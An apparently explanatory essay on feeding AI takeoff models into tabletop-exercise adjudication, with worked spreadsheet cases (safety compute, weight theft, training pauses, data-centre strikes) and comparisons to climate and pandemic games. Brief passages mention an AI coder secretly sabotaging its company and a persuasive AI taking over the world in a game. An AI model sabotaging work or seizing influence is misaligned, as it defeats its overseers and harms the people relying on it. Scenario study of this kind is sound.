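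The main obstacle to using GATE in a game is its planner, which makes decisions that players also need to make, such as whether a company cuts its AI budget. In the basic version, the planner also has perfect foresight, so investment in the first turn already depends on what AI will be worth many years later. If a government player announces a surprise moratorium in the third turn, investment in the first two turns will have been optimal for a future without the moratorium. The adjudicator could keep the state of the world at that point and solve the rest again under the new restriction. An optional add-on makes investors unsure how capable AI will become and has them revise their beliefs as they see results, which is closer to how players behave.

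### Coding, experiments and research taste

Davidson's model and GATE both simulate the period after AI has taken over all AI research, but the AI Futures Project notes that neither team claims to model it well. Much of the drama in a takeoff exercise happens during this period. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 is designed to model it more directly, by following the research of one leading AI company.

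The new model replaced the takeoff forecast that the same group published with AI 2027. That forecast estimated how long research would take without AI's help, then shortened those estimates according to how much AI would speed up the work, but it left out growth in compute. The new model's inputs are the company's compute, its human staff, and the percentages of compute that go to training, experiments and AI coders. Its main state variables are training compute and software efficiency.

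Coding comes first. For each type of coding task, the model adds up human and AI labour:

G_i = L_i + η_i × A_i

G_i is the total labour on task i, L_i is the human labour on it, and A_i is the compute that runs AI on it. η_i (eta) is how much human labour a unit of that compute replaces. It is zero until effective compute reaches the level the task requires, then rises. The model combines the tasks so that a shortage of labour on one holds back the others. For example, a company with very capable AI for nine of its ten tasks still has to wait for people to do the tenth.

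A hundred times as much coding labour is also worth much less than a hundred times as much speed, since large teams are hard to coordinate. The model takes roughly the square root, which gives 10. This figure then goes into the equation for experiments:

X = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is experiment throughput, the rate at which the company completes experiments. N is the square root of coding labour. K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, because extra compute also brings diminishing returns. The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ (rho) is about −0.155, and because it is negative, no amount of coding labour can fully make up for missing compute.

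The model also tracks research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand has 3.7. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, starting with the weakest, and the company's taste, T, is the average of the result. Research effort, R, is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, and it drives software progress:

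R = T × X

(dS/dt) / S = S^(−φ) × R

This is the earlier research equation with R in place of the money. The progress multiplier is a company's R with AI divided by the R it would have with the same chips but no AI.

Suppose α is two-thirds, and K, N, X and T all equal 1 for a company without AI. If AI gives the company a hundred times as much coding labour, N rises to 10 and X to about 2. If AI also raises the company's taste to 1.5, research effort and the multiplier are both about 3. Even unlimited coding labour would raise X only to about 14 in this example, because the experiments would still need chips.

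If the company now halves its experiment compute, K falls to 0.64 and X to 1.4. Research continues at 71 per cent of its former speed, close to the 70 per cent that the designer in the opening example wrote into a table. But the progress multiplier only falls from about 3.0 to 2.9, because losing the chips would have slowed researchers without AI almost as much. Research speed is therefore the better number for an adjudicator to report, since the multiplier would give the team the impression that its move had almost no effect.

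The same move slows research more later in the game. Once coding labour is practically unlimited, experiments depend only on chips, and halving the compute for them cuts research to 64 per cent of its former speed.

The test for acceleration also changes, because research taste now plays the role that extra AI researchers played in the simpler case. Let k be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With coding and chips held fixed, progress speeds up if k is greater than φ. In Lifland's median settings of December 2025, k was about 0.25 and φ about 0.32, so each doubling of the multiplier takes about 20 per cent longer than the one before. But he was unsure of both numbers, and the doublings got faster in 38 per cent of his simulations. New chips can also keep a takeoff going where taste alone isn't enough.

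The AI Futures Project has revised the model during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier. The original version estimated the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, adds two other ways to make that estimate, one based on coding uplift and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company. Its three forecasters each choose how much weight to give the results.

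For a game about pausing AI, another August change matters more. In earlier versions, a new algorithm improved the company's best AI immediately, but now the company has to train a system with it first. If a government bans large training runs but allows research to continue, software efficiency should keep rising during the ban while the best available system stays the same. The first training run afterwards would include several turns of improvements at once. A ban on experiments would let far fewer improvements accumulate, so the adjudicator will probably ask players who agree to "a pause" which kind they mean.

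### What the milestones mean

The model's most readable outputs are dates for five milestones. In order, they are the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR), Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI).

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| AC | Replace a company's whole coding staff. Using 5 per cent of the company's compute, it would match today's human coders working without AI. |
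| SAR | Replace all human AI researchers, with research taste equal to the best of them. |
| SIAR | Surpass the company's best researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the median. |
| TED-AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95 per cent of today's remote jobs in the US. |
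| ASI | Surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional. |

The first three describe work inside an AI company, which is what the equations model. The last two, which governments in the exercise will care about most, describe work in general. The model's developers warn that they translated very roughly from work inside an AI company to work in general.

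The Automated Coder is also a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, where the AI Futures Project's exercise begins. AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as AI that could, with 5 per cent of an AI company's compute, run 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. An organiser who replaces the old graph with one from the new model and starts the game at the Automated Coder would therefore be starting at an earlier point in the scenario.

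### Which inputs a player could move

In each model, some inputs represent decisions a company or government could make, and others describe how research, the economy or the physical world works.

| Model | A player could move | No player controls |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Spending on training, chips and research; a limit on training runs | The training requirement; the gap between 20 and 100 per cent automation; how fast ideas get harder to find |
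| *GATE* | Investment in chips and research, and the split between training and inference, by overriding the planner; research subsidies | Returns to research; how automation depends on effective compute; physical limits on chips, software and heat |
| AI Futures Model | Total compute; its division between training, experiments and AI coders; staff numbers; the type and length of a pause | How fast ideas get harder to find; how quickly AI's research taste improves; how far coding can make up for missing compute |

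The AI Futures Model is the easiest to use for a company's moves because it divides compute by fixed percentages rather than using a planner, so a team can just change the percentages. One of its developers has pointed out that if the model instead chose the percentages to maximize a company's effective compute at the end of the year, the company would put everything into experiments and then, on a certain date, switch everything to training. He thought a fixed deadline like this unnatural, but a game with an announced final turn has one. A team that understood the equations could exploit it, which is a reason not to tell players which turn will be the last.

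Staff are harder to handle than chips. Poaching a rival's star researcher is an obvious move in a game about AI companies, but it has almost no effect in the AI Futures Model. A researcher with a research taste of 3.7 who joins a thousand colleagues with an average of 1 raises that average by about a quarter of one per cent. Someone who sets the direction for everyone else is surely worth more than that, so the adjudicator would have to adjust the result by hand.

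Government moves fit *GATE* better. It has an optional setting in which research also benefits people other than the investors who fund it, so investors spend too little. A player who offers subsidies could reduce that shortfall. *GATE* also limits how fast chip production can expand. A player could partly loosen those limits, since a government might speed up factory permits, but it couldn't build the factories in a single turn.

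The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This assumption suits a tabletop exercise because players may impose a slowdown themselves. If they did, and the forecast already included some chance of one, the adjudicator would count part of its effect twice.

### What a game needs and the models lack

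None of the three models has rival players. GATE has one planner for the whole economy, which Epoch AI chose partly to avoid guessing how AI markets would be organised. The AI Futures Model covers only the leading company. A designer could run a separate copy for each team, but the copies would not affect each other. This would probably make the gap between the teams too wide, because in reality a company that falls behind reads its rival's papers, hires its staff and studies its products.

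Modelling theft takes at least two different adjustments, depending on what is stolen. A team that steals a system's weights gets a finished system but not the knowledge of how to build the next one, so its AI labour should jump to the victim's level while its own software efficiency stays the same. If it steals the training methods instead, its software efficiency should jump, but it still has to do its own training run. The AI Futures Project's exercise begins just after a theft of weights, but its model has no equation for such a theft.

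The models also leave out secrecy. They give the actual state of AI progress in the exercise, while a player knows only what other teams have announced, leaked or failed to hide. If the adjudicator shows every team the full graph, they all learn their rivals' true progress without having to gather intelligence.

The equations do not include alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. An AI coder that secretly sabotages its company's work is therefore counted the same as an honest one. In the August update, Halstead lists alignment among the factors outside the model and thinks it could plausibly become the bottleneck for automating coding. For the company that moved half of its computers to safety work, the model only subtracts those chips from the research budget. It can be used to calculate how much the move slows research, but not how much the company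 benefits from the safety work.

The models are least helpful when players ask what the AI can do. The AI Futures Model now shows progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI systems. The August update puts the leading systems at 161, rising by 15 points a year, so two more years at that pace would take them to 191. An adjudicator can't tell from that score, or from the effective compute behind it, whether the AI could shut down a rival's power grid or talk a general out of an order.

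## From a player's move to a capability result

After a team announces its move and before the next turn, an adjudicator who uses a model has to put the move into the model's terms, run the update, turn the resulting number into a description of what the AI can do, and tell each player what that player would know. The model only does the update, so the other steps are left to the adjudicator. A spreadsheet with two lines of arithmetic is enough to illustrate this.

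### Putting the move into model terms

In the opening example, a company announces that it is moving half of its research computers to safety work. The spreadsheet has one input for this, r, the share of research compute that the company keeps on capabilities, meaning work that makes its AI better. (This r and the m below are unrelated to the r and m in the previous section's equations.) The obvious translation is r = 0.5.

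The adjudicator should still ask the team what it means by safety work. Researchers who teach an AI to follow instructions more reliably usually make it more useful too. If a fifth of the transferred computers are used for this kind of work, r is 0.6. Legislators would face the same problem, so IFP's proposal starts by specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. The team also has to say when the move starts. A company that moves its computers halfway through the turn keeps an average of 75 per cent on capabilities over the three months.

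Many moves don't correspond to any input in the spreadsheet. If a team lobbies Congress, the adjudicator judges whether it succeeds, and changes the spreadsheet only if the result affects an input, such as the company's supply of chips. Teams will also announce that their best people are going to look for better algorithms. Every AI company already does this, and the spreadsheet's starting growth rate includes the results, so the move is not a reason to raise it.

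### Running the update

The spreadsheet and its settings are invented for illustration. Let x be the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute that a company has gained since the start of the game. In each three-month turn,

gain in x = 0.15 + 0.12 × m × √r

m = 2^(x/d)

The 0.15 comes from hardware, as the company trains on more and better chips, and the rest comes from software. The square root represents diminishing returns, so a company that halves its research compute keeps 71 per cent of its software progress. The progress multiplier at the start of the turn is m, and d is the number of orders of magnitude it takes to double m.

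The multiplier m begins at 1 and counts only later speed-ups, because the 0.12 already includes whatever help AI gives at the start. A true progress multiplier would start above 1, since AI already helps with research. Kwa (2026) infers from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output there, although others at METR disagree.

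In the first turn, a company that keeps all its computers on capabilities gains 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27. One that moves half of them elsewhere gains 0.15 + 0.085, or about 0.23. The table extends both cases to a year, first with d = 1 and then with d = 0.5. Each cell gives x, with m in brackets.

| End of turn | Racing, d = 1 | Half to safety, d = 1 | Racing, d = 0.5 | Half to safety, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
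| 1 | 0.27 (1.2) | 0.23 (1.2) | 0.27 (1.5) | 0.23 (1.4) |
| 2 | 0.56 (1.5) | 0.48 (1.4) | 0.59 (2.3) | 0.50 (2.0) |
| 3 | 0.89 (1.9) | 0.75 (1.7) | 1.02 (4.1) | 0.82 (3.1) |
| 4 | 1.26 (2.4) | 1.05 (2.1) | 1.66 (10.0) | 1.24 (5.6) |

With d = 1, a year of racing gives a multiplier of 2.4, and a year with half the computers on safety gives 2.1. With d = 0.5, the same choices give 10.0 and 5.6. The value of d, which the designer sets before the event, therefore affects research speed far more than the choice between racing and safety, which players could spend most of an afternoon debating.

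Moving computers to safety and halving d affect effective compute about equally. Giving half its computers to safety lowers a company's effective compute by 0.22 orders of magnitude with d = 1 and by 0.42 with d = 0.5. Halving d from 1 to 0.5 raises effective compute by 0.40 orders of magnitude for a company that races and by 0.19 for one that makes the move to safety. A company that makes that move under the faster setting (d = 0.5) therefore ends up with almost exactly the same effective compute as one that races under the slower setting (d = 1).

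The result depends much less on d if the adjudicator announces it as a delay. After four turns, the company that chose safety is about seven and a half weeks behind its racing rival with d = 1, and eight and a half weeks behind with d = 0.5. After the first turn, it is only about 12 days behind, much less than the free adjudicator's "about six weeks". This is mainly because the move slows only software in the spreadsheet, and hardware supplies more than half of the first turn's progress.

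The growth rates are close to real ones. A gain of 0.27 per turn makes effective compute grow about twelvefold in a year, and Forethought estimates that recent growth for AI training was about tenfold a year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or thirteenfold together. But software accounts for more of the growth in METR's model than in the spreadsheet. With METR's rates and d = 1, the year of safety work reduces the gain by 0.34 orders of magnitude instead of 0.22. A designer can therefore get the total growth right and still misjudge the effect of the players' move by a third or more.

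Evidence for d is harder to find. The most similar published parameter is in the same METR model, which has eight parameters to the AI Futures Model's 33. METR assumes that raising the share of research tasks that AI can do from 50 to 73 per cent takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Under this assumption, once AI does most of the tasks, research labour doubles in speed with every 0.45 to 1.26 orders of magnitude of effective compute, a range that includes both settings of d.

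But experiments also need compute, so in METR's model doubling labour raises research output by at most 27 per cent. With this limit included, even the combination most favourable to fast progress gives a d of about 1.3. On these assumptions, which METR calls deliberately conservative, d = 1 is already fast and d = 0.5 is far too fast. Improvements in AI's research taste, which the model leaves out, could lower d again.

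Larger models can depend just as heavily on one number. METR points out that in the AI Futures Model, the parameter that governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could by itself move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The length of the step also affects the result. The spreadsheet holds m fixed for three months, although research would speed up within that time. If the designer instead updates m monthly, with a third of the growth in each step, the racing company's x after a year is only slightly higher with d = 1, at 1.33 instead of 1.26. With d = 0.5, x is 2.27 instead of 1.66, and m is 23 instead of 10.

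The faster version would also give implausible results in a longer game. In its fifth turn, m reaches about 65, and in the sixth the company gains almost eight orders of magnitude in three months. Forethought estimates that software has only 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement left once AI has fully automated AI research. The simplest fix is to cap m. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with the time needed for experiments limiting the speedup. They stressed how unsure they were, but a cap of 20 would at least keep m within the range they considered possible.

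### Turning the number into a capability

An x of 1.26 means the company has about 18 times the effective compute it started with, which isn't much use to someone playing a defence minister.

One way to translate a player's move into a capability result is through the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models time horizon as a power of effective compute. The paper tests part of this relationship on two families of language models, each with small and large versions trained using the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the line flattened slightly for the largest models.

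They estimate that software efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. They find that OpenAI's compute has grown at about the same rate as its models' time horizons, which doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Together, these figures imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute roughly triples the time horizon. If the game starts with a 12-hour horizon and d = 1, then after a year the racing company's AI has a horizon of about 50 hours and the other company's has one of about 39. Both are roughly a working week, so players might reasonably treat the two systems as equally capable.

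The conversion is only as accurate as the trend it uses, and time horizons have grown faster in recent years. If they double every four months while effective compute grows as before, the racing company's AI reaches a time horizon of more than 140 hours, or almost a month of full-time work.

An adjudicator can also match the multiplier to a published scenario. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has automated most of its research by the time it reaches a multiplier of 10, and it later builds a superhuman AI researcher. The adjudicator could describe the racing company in the d = 0.5 game in similar terms, after multiplying m by whatever speed-up AI already provided at the start. The description would then reflect the views in *AI 2027* as well as the spreadsheet's output.

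Neither translation covers hacking, persuasion or weapons, so the designer has to write those descriptions by hand, preferably before the event. A card for x between 1.0 and 1.5 might describe an AI that can break into an ordinary company's network alone but needs human experts to attack a power grid. These descriptions can affect the game more than the number does. In an AI Futures Project exercise in which Thomas Kwa took part, an AI that was very good at persuasion, but not yet superhuman, could effectively take over the world early in the game because everyone who mattered had an AI adviser. He wasn't sure that real AI systems would be so persuasive. If the card had described a less persuasive AI with the same effective compute, the game would have gone very differently.

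### Telling each player what that player would know

The adjudicator now has a result that no one in the real world would have in full. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that governments in its games could not assess the risk with confidence because they depended on what the AI developer chose to share.

An extra spreadsheet column for what outsiders see can help recreate that uncertainty. Suppose rivals can judge a company only by its public products, which are one turn behind its internal AI. At the end of the fourth turn with d = 0.5, the racing company is at 1.66 but its rivals see 1.02, so they underestimate its effective compute by a factor of more than four. With d = 1, the factor is only about 2.4. The same delay hides more when progress is faster, and players may not realize this until someone shows them the true figures after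 the game.

A person has to decide what else the other teams learn. The rival may have a source inside the company, or a government may have the right to inspect it. Even the company's team shouldn't receive m to one decimal place, since real companies have to infer it from evidence such as counts of merged code, and Kwa and his colleagues could not agree on what those counts meant. The adjudicator might tell the company's team that its staff think they are working two to four times as fast as a year ago. The adjudicator should record the true value privately, along with what each team heard, because otherwise nobody can work out later whether a team misjudged its rival or had bad information.

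### Stolen model weights

Suppose that a lagging company, at x = 0.56, steals the weights of the leader's best AI, at x = 1.26. Changing the thief's x to 1.26 would overstate its gain, because the immediate jump of 0.70 orders of magnitude would also credit it with the leader's training methods and the chips to use them, which it did not steal.

A better spreadsheet has two columns for each company, one for the best AI it can run and one for the best AI it could train. The theft raises the first to 1.26 and leaves the second at 0.56. The stolen AI then helps the thief's own research, raising m from 1.5 to 2.4. With d = 1, the thief gains 0.44 in the next turn instead of 0.33, and it can train an AI as good as the stolen one in a little under five months instead of six, about five weeks sooner. With d = 0.5, it can do so in about two and a half months instead of almost four and a half, about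 eight weeks sooner. The choice of d could therefore change whether players think the theft was worth the risk of a war.

The AI Futures Project's graph shows the best internal AI at each project. The thief's line would meet the leader's, so the graph would not show the gap between the AI the thief can run and the AI it can train.

People still have to decide whether the theft works. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* could persuade an adjudicator to give the thief good odds, but knowing that datacenters are vulnerable doesn't establish how likely a theft is to succeed. The adjudicator also has to judge how many copies of the stolen AI the thief's chips can run, since a company with a tenth of the leader's chips would get much less research out of the same AI. Someone also has to decide when the victim finds out, which will probably affect the next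 few turns more than the thief's extra research does.

### A treaty that pauses training but not algorithm research

If governments ban large training runs for six months, any better algorithms and extra chips from those months should still count once training resumes. An adjudicator in a hurry might overlook them and leave x unchanged for two turns.

The spreadsheet can handle this with another column for progress that no company has yet used in training. Suppose the pause begins after the second turn of the racing game with d = 1. Since no company has a new AI, m stays at 1.48. Software adds 0.18 to the new column each turn and hardware adds 0.15, so the column reaches 0.66 by the end of the pause. The first training run after the pause raises x from 0.56 to 1.22, compared with 1.26 for a company that never paused.

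By this calculation, the treaty prevents a more capable AI for six months, and then capability jumps to almost the level it would have reached anyway. With d = 0.5, the pause sets companies back further, because they lack the help of the better systems they would have trained in the meantime. They restart at 1.44 instead of 1.66. If the treaty also stops companies from adding chips, the first run with d = 1 reaches only 0.92.

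The calculation probably overstates the researchers' progress, because it assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace whatever happens to experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that this compute drives algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth of research compute eventually halves the growth of time horizons. They chose that assumption partly for simplicity, and it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. If a treaty froze experiment compute as well, algorithmic progress under their equation would slow to between 61 and 84 per cent of its former pace after six months, using METR's range for how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

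Even unlimited small experiments might not be enough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, researchers who can't do large runs may struggle to find or test the next one. An adjudicator who finds this convincing could credit only half of the software progress made during the pause, though no one has measured the right fraction. Crediting half would lower the restart from 1.22 to 1.04.

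The players also have to agree on the treaty's wording, including whether a very large experiment counts as training and whether a company may keep improving an AI it has already built. The adjudicator then decides who cheats, who notices, and how long the first training run after the ban takes. Companies might also move chips from training to experiments, which would increase research compute during the pause and make r greater than 1.

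### A strike on data centres

In the exercise Thomas Kwa took part in, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important, because a month of its production was now much larger relative to the compute that remained.

The spreadsheet could not have produced this result, because it has a growth rate for hardware but no count of chips. It would keep adding 0.15 each turn even after the data centres were destroyed. Lowering x would be the wrong correction, because a company that still has a copy of its AI's weights is as good at building AI as before, but has fewer chips for running the AI, doing experiments and training the next system.

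Suppose the world has 100 units of chips, and all of the spreadsheet's hardware growth comes from buying more of them. An increase of 0.15 orders of magnitude per turn then adds 41 units, or about 14 a month. If missiles destroy 80 units, a month's production rises from 14 per cent of the world's stock to about 70 per cent. A country that had no chips left but secured all of the next month's production would own about two-fifths of the world's total. If the factories keep running at the same rate, the world is back to 100 units in six months.

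Software is easier to adjust. If a company loses four-fifths of its chips, setting r = 0.2 cuts its software progress to 45 per cent of the former rate. The square root probably understates the harm of a large loss, because the company also has less compute for training. For a cut of nine-tenths, the square root slows software progress to about a third of its former rate. In a version of the AI Futures Model adapted to study such cuts, the same cut made the rest of the takeoff take about six times as long, in the median case, as it would have if compute had merely stopped growing.

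Sabotage would need a different entry from missiles, because the chips may survive. According to the report that TIME covers, an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. In the spreadsheet, those chips would disappear for two to four turns and then come back. The report also predicts that China would delay shipments of repair parts, so a player could make the outage longer. Unlike the spreadsheet, *GATE* makes rapid rebuilding more expensive, but it has no equation for a rival that withholds electrical transformers.

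The adjudicator has to decide how many missiles get through, whether the weights survive elsewhere, and whether the attacked country strikes back. Most of the later game depends on Taiwan. Its factories might keep working, stop because of a blockade, or sell all their output to the highest bidder. The players will want to negotiate or fight over that before anyone enters a number for the next turn.

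## Role-play exercises in other fields that run on a simulation

No published AI exercise seems to recalculate AI progress from the players' moves. Military games also use models, but the closest working precedent is World Climate, a game that climate educators have run for years. Players negotiate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, a facilitator enters their pledges in a simulation called C-ROADS, and everyone sees the resulting warming before the next round. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 42,000 players in 77 countries between August 2015 and May 2018. Players have ranged from middle-school students to UN officials, according to the *World Climate Facilitator's Guide* (Jones, Johnston and colleagues, 2018).

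### A round of World Climate

Players form six delegations: the US, the EU, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. The facilitator plays the UN Secretary-General or the head of the UN's climate secretariat, and asks the delegations for an agreement that keeps warming in 2100 well below 2 °C. Each delegation gets a two-page briefing on its interests but can decide whatever it likes.

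Each delegation decides how its fossil fuel emissions will change, how hard it will work to protect or plant forests, and how much money it will pay into the UN's Green Climate Fund or ask from it. For example, India's team might announce that its emissions will stop growing in 2040 and fall by 2 per cent a year from 2045. The facilitator types in those three numbers and two forest numbers, which are on a scale from 0 to 100. At five numbers per delegation, the whole agreement comes to about 30 numbers. The facilitator doesn't enter the money, so it affects the simulated climate only if it leads another delegation to pledge deeper cuts.

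In the experience of Rooney-Varga and colleagues, the first round always falls short, and the pledges often lead to about 3.3 °C of warming. Players are surprised and ask why. In many sessions their pledges make global emissions peak between 2030 and 2040 and then fall slightly, so they expect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to fall as well. The graph shows it still rising. The facilitator then compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, in which the water rises for as long as more flows in than drains out:

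dA/dt = E − R

The oceans and land now remove about half of the carbon dioxide emitted each year, and the rest stays in the atmosphere. If yearly emissions are 10 units and removals are 5, the atmosphere gains 5 units. If the players cut emissions to 8 and removals stay the same, it still gains 3.

The delegations then negotiate again, and the facilitator enters their new pledges. A session takes between an hour and a half and three hours, which sometimes leaves time for a third round. *WORLD CLIMATE* (Sterman, Franck and colleagues, 2015) describes the protocol, and the materials are free, so a teacher can run the game without help from its designers.

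### What C-ROADS calculates, and what players can see of it

C-ROADS takes emissions and land use as inputs and calculates how carbon moves between the air, plants, soils and four layers of ocean. It also tracks other greenhouse gases and the heat the Earth absorbs and loses. Its outputs include greenhouse gas concentrations, global temperature, sea level and ocean acidity.

A C-ROADS simulation takes about one second on a laptop. Climate Interactive's *C-ROADS Technical Reference* explains that the model is fast because it simplifies and aggregates. It represents emissions by region but simulates only one global climate, so it can't project how much rain a delegation's farmers will get. Its developers calibrate it against climate scientists' much larger models, which do represent such detail. A takeoff model for a tabletop exercise could be simplified in the same way, but its designer has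 no larger, trusted model of AI progress to calibrate it against.

C-ROADS also has no built-in planner like the one in *GATE*. According to Climate Interactive, it does not assume that decisions are optimal, so the players can make the decisions.

Players can change the default settings, such as the climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, or the amount of methane that escapes from the thawing Arctic. A delegation that thinks the model overestimates warming can therefore change the number it doubts and see the effect a second later. The change usually won't make a weak pledge adequate, because carbon dioxide keeps accumulating whatever the sensitivity is.

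The technical reference (Fiddaman, Siegel and colleagues, 2023) gives the model's equations and data sources. Climate Interactive also publishes its scientific review process, a log of updates and the details of its default scenario. The log matters because two groups that make identical pledges a year apart may see slightly different warming if the model has changed in between. Climate Interactive's *C-ROADS User Guide* records a changed default value in August 2023 and a new version of the model that December.

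### Did the game work?

Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed players shortly before and after 39 sessions held between September 2015 and October 2017. The sessions had 2,042 participants in eight countries, aged from 11 to over 75. The surveys asked about the causes and effects of climate change, how participants felt about it, and what they intended to do. The analysis covered only the 42 per cent of participants who had no previous experience of the game and filled in enough of both surveys.

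Scores rose on every measure. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and the effect size, which is the gain divided by the typical spread between people. The paper treats an effect size of 0.3 as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knows the effects of climate change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
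| Understands how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Feels urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Feels hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intends to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The gains are modest. The row on accumulation is the most useful for adjudication because it concerns the result that players most often question. About half of the players still got the answer wrong after a session in which the simulation displayed it and the facilitator could explain it with a bathtub analogy. An open model lets players challenge a result, but many may not understand it well enough to do so.

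Players who gained more urgency and hope also gained more intention to act, while gains in knowledge made no significant difference. American players who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much as the others. So did players who took part only because an unrelated course required it, which makes it less likely that the players' prior enthusiasm explains the results.

Some of the more striking results should be interpreted with care. The third of players who began with the least urgency showed a large gain, with an effect size of 0.86, while the third who began with the most showed none. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute this to people near the top of a scale having little room to rise. But part of the same pattern would appear without any game, because some people score unusually low on a first survey by chance and closer to the average on the second. Members of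 the project team also ran 29 of the 39 sessions, although self-taught facilitators did about as well on every measure except hope.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. The first survey may itself have made people pay more attention, and a good lecture might have done as much. The study also can't separate the effect of the simulation from that of the role-play. Players spent most of the session arguing with each other, and they might have left just as worried if the facilitator had announced "about three degrees" without running the simulation. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign groups to play the same negotiation with either C-ROADS or a facilitator's estimate. Designers of AI exercises would learn more from that experiment than from another survey of players, especially if the experiment also measured whether players trusted the result and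 whether they negotiated differently after seeing it.

Later research looks at what players do afterwards. The MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative describes interviews with 12 World Climate students between two weeks and nine months after they played. The researchers had invited the 39 students whose sense of urgency rose most, so the interviews can show how the game affects people when it works, but not how often it works. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* (2022) credits "group deliberation guided by interaction with the C-ROADS model" with improving students' knowledge, which again doesn't separate the effect of the deliberation from the effect of the model.

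Climate Interactive's newer game, the Climate Action Simulation, uses a related model called En-ROADS. Rooney-Varga (2019) reported gains in knowledge from an initial evaluation. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) summarises research on more than 1,200 participants. Many took some action on climate change that they attributed to the game, and the effects lasted for months. This is better evidence than a stated intention, but players can't know what they would have done without the game, let alone after the same game without the simulation.

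### Epidemic models, with and without the players' decisions

Pandemic exercises show that a model can supply the numbers in a game without adjudicating anything. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partners held Event 201, an exercise about a fictional pandemic that starts in South America. According to *Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019), the case numbers came from a model that simulated the disease spreading through 300 of the world's largest cities, with each infected person infecting 1.7 others on average at the start. Half of the cases were severe, and 14 per cent of those patients died.

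The curve of case numbers was almost certainly fixed beforehand, so the players could not change it by discussing travel bans. Rivers dated the description a week before the event, assumed that governments failed to control the disease adequately, and gave no way to enter the players' decisions. She also warned that real outbreaks change course, usually slowing down, as people change their behaviour. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X Model* (2022) describes a similar model for another of the centre's exercises.

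A fixed curve is fine for getting officials to talk about a severe pandemic, just as a fixed script is fine for RAND's AI crises. But people can later treat the exercise's death toll as a forecast. When the real coronavirus appeared a few months later, Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* offered Event 201's 65 million deaths as an estimate of what the virus might do, though it called the figure "likely far too high". Rivers' description now opens with a disclaimer that the model can't be applied to that virus.

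*A New Method of Exercising Pandemic Preparedness Through an Interactive Simulation* (Araz, Jehn and colleagues, 2010) describes a flu exercise that Arizona State University held in April 2008 for its president, police, health staff and other officials. Players could change the simulated epidemic. The model divided people into those who could catch the disease, those who had caught it but were not yet infectious, those who were infectious, and those who had recovered or died, with separate counts for groups such as commuting students, students in residence halls and essential staff.

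At critical moments, the organisers paused the model and asked the players whether to close the campus. If they said yes, the model moved commuting students into an evacuated group, who met fewer people, while students in residence halls stayed there and had more contacts. The model then resumed from the same point, with the consequences of the decision included. A facilitator working from memory could easily forget the effect on students in residence halls and announce that closing the campus had helped everyone.

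Players could also change the death rate, the contact rates and other settings, but Araz and colleagues concede that players had no real-time statistics to help them decide which values were realistic. This is a problem for any exercise that lets players adjust a model, because a team that dislikes a result can change a number without good reason.

All 32 participants answered a survey, and 22 agreed that the scenarios and the model were plausible and realistic. One question covered both, so some of them may have been responding to the video newscasts rather than the model. The organisers concluded that the timing of a closure strongly affects how bad the epidemic gets, but that conclusion came from the model and depends on its assumptions about who meets whom.

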